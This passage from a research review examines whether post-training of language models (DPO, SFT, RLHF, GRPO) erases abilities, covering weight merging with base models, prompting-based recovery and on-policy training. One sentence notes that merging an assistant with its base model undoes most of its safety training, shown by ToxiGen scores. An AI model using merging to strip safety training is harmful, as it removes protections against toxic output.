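Qwen's GSM8K score fell at every step, losing 9.5 points by λ = 1, the strength DPO actually produced, and almost 17 points in all. Llama's rose by 3.6 points up to λ = 1, then fell to 2.3 points below its starting score. TruthfulQA scores rose steadily in both families, as expected from training that favours honest answers.

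Qwen's steady decline on GSM8K is good evidence that this preference training lowered its score, but weaker evidence that Qwen became worse at arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues tested the models zero-shot with a standard evaluation package, but did not state whether they used a chat template or how they extracted the answers. GSM8K answers are free text, so a change in style could prevent the package from extracting some of them. Qwen's score fell by only 2 points on MMLU, which the package normally scores from the probabilities of the answer options, without extracting text. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so this doesn't settle whether Qwen got worse at arithmetic.

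The difference between families is also hard to interpret. The team tried several learning rates and values of β and kept the best configuration, so λ = 1 may not represent the same amount of change in Qwen and Llama.

In one of their examples, a model solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a row of parking spaces. When then asked to "list car colors in order from last to first", it listed popular car colours, beginning with black and white. When the researchers added "According to the above passage", it gave the correct order. The model could still work out the order of the cars, but it no longer reliably took a follow-up question to refer to the earlier text. DPO had used only single-turn conversations, and Qwen's scores on second questions dropped as λ rose beyond 0.5.

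### Helpfulness training and moral reasoning

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared two kinds of training on a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been further trained on texts about compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 general instructions and answers from the Dolly dataset, and another on 5,000 programming examples. Both used LoRA with the same settings. The team tested both copies on MORU, a set of questions about morally uncertain situations. One asks how much the death of 10,000 microbes on a moon of Jupiter should matter if billions more live there. A language model graded whether the replies considered points such as harm and trade-offs.

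On 67 English questions, the starting model scored 58.0%, the helpfulness-trained model 46.4% and the programming-trained model 71.9%. Helpfulness training therefore lowered the score by 11.6 points. The two trained models were 25.5 points apart, but more than half of that gap came from programming training, which raised the score by 13.9 points.

On a larger set that added Malay and Hindi questions, the helpfulness model scored 52.3% and the programming model 51.2%. The programming model's 25.5-point lead in English didn't recur in this second run, where it led by only 2.8 points on the 67 English questions, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seawell and colleagues attribute the missing overall gap mainly to Hindi, because the programming model replied in Hindi more often and both models' Hindi replies received lower grades. But Hindi can't be the main reason. Had the English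 lead stayed at 25.5 points, the programming model would have led by about 6 points overall, even with its lower Hindi score. The results therefore don't establish that the effect depends on language.

The quality of the data is another possible cause. Dolly contains errors and poorly written answers, and about one in ten of the helpfulness model's sampled replies was garbled. Its answer to the question about microbes included "I'm not a space bot phycologist". A model trained on cleaner helpful answers might not have lost anything. The study also did not test a third kind of training, such as mathematics, which could have shown whether helpfulness data was unusually harmful or programming data unusually useful.

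## Whether the lost ability can be recovered

A lower score after post-training may mean that a model has lost an ability, or only that it no longer shows it. One way to tell is to try to restore the score with a change too small to teach the skill. If that works, the model still had the skill and post-training had only suppressed it. For example, InstructGPT's SFT model caught up with GPT-3 on DROP when it was given worked examples.

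A remedy that restores a lost ability is stronger evidence that the ability survived post-training when the remedy itself could have taught the model little. A longer prompt adds little, but brief retraining can teach a skill as well as revive it, so the same retraining should also be tested on a similar model that never had the skill. For example, if 50 training examples raised the damaged model from 20% to 60% but the comparison model only from 20% to 25%, most of the damaged model's gain would be recovery. If no remedy works, the ability is more likely to have been erased, but this can't be certain because nobody can try every prompt.

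Recovering an ability through model merging, a popular remedy, doesn't show that the post-trained model still had it, because merging brings back weights from the base model.

### Averaging the weights

Merging takes two models with the same design and averages each weight in one with the matching weight in the other:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

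The result is the base model at λ = 0 and the post-trained model at λ = 1. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the post-trained model, a merge at λ = 0.7 sets it to 0.27. Merging requires no training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either parent. A variant called SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. When the two sets point in nearly the same direction, both methods give nearly the same model.

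Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and then applied a simple form of RLHF, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and is trained on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. They then averaged the model's weights from before and after RLHF.

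Averaging, stopping early, LoRA, and penalties on changes to the weights or outputs all reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when the mix had four times as much of that text as RLHF data, though this was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

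Lin and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2, which takes a fifth of each weight from the RLHF model. They also developed a version that mixes different layers in different proportions. On Zephyr-7B-β, an assistant trained with DPO, this version raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 slightly. They note that merging reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Both of the models they merged had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiments don't measure losses from that earlier stage.

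Merging can do more than restore what training removed. In one experiment, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF in only the first third of the layers improved both the test scores and the reward. The reward had been lower before RLHF, so the further gain can't have been an old ability coming back.

### Merging assistants with their base models

Hu and colleagues merged base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their post-trained versions. They tried nine values of λ with up to three merging methods. The table shows results for SLERP merges of two of the models, using IFEval to measure instruction-following.

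| λ | Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA (%) | Llama, ECE on GPQA | Llama, IFEval (%) | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro (%) | Gemma, ECE on MMLU-Pro | Gemma, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 31.5 | 0.058 | 7.8 | 49.4 | 0.037 | 20.3 |
| 0.5 | 31.1 | 0.075 | 23.7 | 51.9 | 0.219 | 51.9 |
| 0.7 | 33.0 | 0.065 | 28.8 | 51.0 | 0.284 | 64.0 |
| 0.9 | 32.4 | 0.080 | 39.2 | 49.8 | 0.341 | 77.6 |
| 1 (assistant) | 29.1 | 0.320 | 73.0 | 47.8 | 0.478 | 80.6 |

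At λ = 0.7, the merged Llama model scored higher on GPQA than either of the models it was made from, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was close to the base model's. But Hu and colleagues chose the best λ using the same test scores they reported, and the highest of nine noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. At λ = 0.5, which they suggest as a default, the merged model was slightly less accurate than the base model.

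The merged model's lead over the base model on GPQA is also small, at 18 answers out of 1,192. GPQA's three question sets overlap, so the 1,192 answers cover only 546 different questions. Each score has a standard error of about two points. Choosing λ on half the questions and testing on the other half would remove the selection problem but increase the noise.

The Gemma gains on MMLU-Pro are more convincing. At λ = 0.5, the 12B and 27B merges both scored more than 4 points above their assistants, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best λ. They also beat their base models by 1.7 and 2.5 points, which is unlikely to be noise on a test as large as MMLU-Pro. Restoring old abilities can't fully explain why a merge outscores both of the models it was made from. Averaging may cancel some of each model's separate errors, or combine the base model's knowledge with the assistant's ability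 to use it.

Some scores change abruptly between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, which is the assistant itself. Llama's ECE on GPQA stays between 0.058 and 0.080 up to λ = 0.9, then jumps to 0.320, and its IFEval score nearly doubles over the same step. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro climbs steadily from 32.1% to 37.8% as λ rises to 0.9, then drops to 32.8% at λ = 1. The last tenth of the weight change could cause these jumps, but a difference in testing seems at least as likely, for instance if only the original assistants received a chat template. If so, part of the apparent recovery through merging is a change in test conditions. Passing the assistant through the merging software at λ = 1 and testing it exactly like the merges would settle this.

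Merging also reverses changes that developers wanted. The Llama merge with the best GPQA score got 28.8% on instruction following, against 73.0% for the assistant. On the hardest MATH problems, Gemma 3 27B fell from 63.1% to 52.6% at λ = 0.5. Hu and colleagues also tested for toxic output with ToxiGen, where higher scores are safer. Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4 as an assistant and 43.3 at λ = 0.5, almost the same as the base model's 43.2. Someone who merges a model to improve its calibration may therefore undo most of its safety training.

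### Where merging fails

Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting. They merged Qwen2.5 7B with its code-specialised version, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with each of two reasoning models, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3. Only the OpenThinker merges did better overall than the model they were meant to repair, and the gain was slight. They also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly. The OpenThinker3 merges often repeated words or phrases and never gave a final answer.

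The team offers two possible reasons. They merged only two checkpoints, while earlier work often merged eight or more, and their pairs of models may have drifted unusually far apart. The number of checkpoints can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues also merged two at a time. Some evidence supports drift. Straight-line and SLERP merges gave almost the same scores in Hu and colleagues' study, but in the merges with the code model, forgetting was 6.1% with one method and 12.3% with the other at the same nominal mix. Weights that were far apart would explain this difference, though the two methods may also have applied the mix differently.

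The studies also merged different kinds of models. Harmon and colleagues' code model had gone through a long second round of pretraining, and their reasoning models had been trained from an assistant model, so none of their pairs consisted of a base model and its ordinary assistant version.

The tests differed too. Hu and colleagues' gains came from tests where software compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, so a merged model could do well without writing a sentence. Harmon and colleagues asked for written reasoning and a final line in a fixed format, so a model that repeats itself will fail even if it knows the answer. On IFEval and MATH, where Hu and colleagues' models had to write, merging usually lowered the assistant's score too. Merging can therefore improve how a model ranks answers while making its writing worse.

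### Recovery by prompting

A prompt leaves the weights alone, so recovery by prompting is better evidence that an ability survived. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue that fine-tuning changes which task a model thinks it has been given; Harmon and colleagues summarise their finding as a skew in "implicit task inference" rather than erased capabilities. One way to write the idea is

$$P(\text{right}\mid x)=\sum_{t}P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{right}\mid x,t)$$

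where x is the prompt and t is a task the model might take it to be. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time when it treats it as a mathematics problem, and never otherwise. If fine-tuning cuts the chance of that reading from 95% to 40%, the score falls from 76% to 32%, although the model is as good at mathematics as before. A clearer prompt could restore the whole loss.

Several failures fit this account, including the model that answered with popular car colours when asked about a puzzle, and the code models whose apparent forgetting shrank when Harmon and colleagues gave them worked examples. But examples can also supply information about the task, so a full recovery with examples is slightly weaker evidence than a recovery from rewording.

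Zhang and colleagues studied recall of medical codes, where the prompt can describe how to search without supplying any facts. To identify code 57.95, which stands for the replacement of a urinary catheter, a model can first recall the chapter, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, then the procedure. They mostly compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models, but one family they tested includes a base model.

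| Qwen2.5-32B versions, accuracy on medical codes (%) | Answer only | Free reasoning | Told to work down the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Ordinary assistant | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| Reasoning model | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

The reasoning model led the base model by 26 points when both answered directly and by 10 when both worked down the hierarchy, so prompting alone closed about three fifths of the gap. In one larger pair, Qwen3-235B, the ordinary assistant overtook the reasoning model, 63.1% to 58.0%, when prompted to search this way. These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning training sacrifices stored facts, at least for this kind of fact. They don't show that every model had stored the exact codes, because the questions are multiple-choice and recalling only the chapter can rule out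 some options.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could also bring facts back. They trained the assistant version of Qwen3-8B on obscure facts it didn't know, then tested it on different facts that probably appeared often in its pretraining data but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. The two sets involved different kinds of relation, so the training data didn't contain the answers. The model recalled 10.1% of the test facts after reinforcement learning, compared with 1.0% after SFT on the same data, so it had evidently stored some facts that it couldn't recall before. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining 90% are missing from the weights or just harder to retrieve.

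The team then varied when the model wrote its training answers. When it trained on correct answers written before training began, it recalled 2.4%. When it kept writing new answers during training and learned from the correct ones, it recalled 9.6%, close to the full reinforcement learning result. Most of the benefit came from training on the model's own current answers, which is called on-policy training.

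### Staying close to the starting model

On-policy training may also prevent losses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. They gave GRPO a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task, and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including MMLU and HumanEval.

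The GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier scores while learning the new task. The SFT models reached similar skill on it only with substantial losses on other tasks, and these losses were largest after mathematics training.

The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one near where the model started. Shenfeld and colleagues show this with a small network that labels images of digits, where any even label counts as right for an even digit. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network gives the even labels a total probability of 0.8, including 0.05 for the label 0. The smallest correction removes the odd labels and scales up the even ones in proportion. Its KL divergence from the starting network is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. SFT on data that labels every even digit 0 produces a network that is just as accurate, but its divergence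 is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0.

Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers produces the smaller correction. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the perfect-accuracy solution that diverges least from the starting model. SFT doesn't tend toward that solution because its training answers come from a source other than the model.

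Across the digit experiments, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence explained 71%. (The best predictor averages over the starting model's answers, KL(π₀‖π), whereas the proof concerns KL(π‖π₀). The reverse measure did almost as well on the digits, at 93%.)

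Part of this correlation is unsurprising, since longer or harsher training tends to increase both divergence and forgetting. Two other experiments are more informative. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would make the digit network perfectly accurate with the least divergence. When they used those labels for SFT, the network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that trained on both right and wrong answers from outside the model behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether the method used wrong answers as examples to avoid.

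This may explain why, in Xie and colleagues' experiments, training a model on refusals it had rewritten in its own words damaged its reasoning less than training it on the originals. It also suggests that SFT would do less damage if it used correct answers that the model could plausibly have written itself.

OpenAI's InstructGPT results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because a much stronger KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but did not restore the lost scores. A rule fitted to three narrow tasks on a 3-billion-parameter model may not extend to training on human preferences, where the reward is a matter of degree. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured forgetting by average scores, which would miss losses like those Yang found on a few individual problems.
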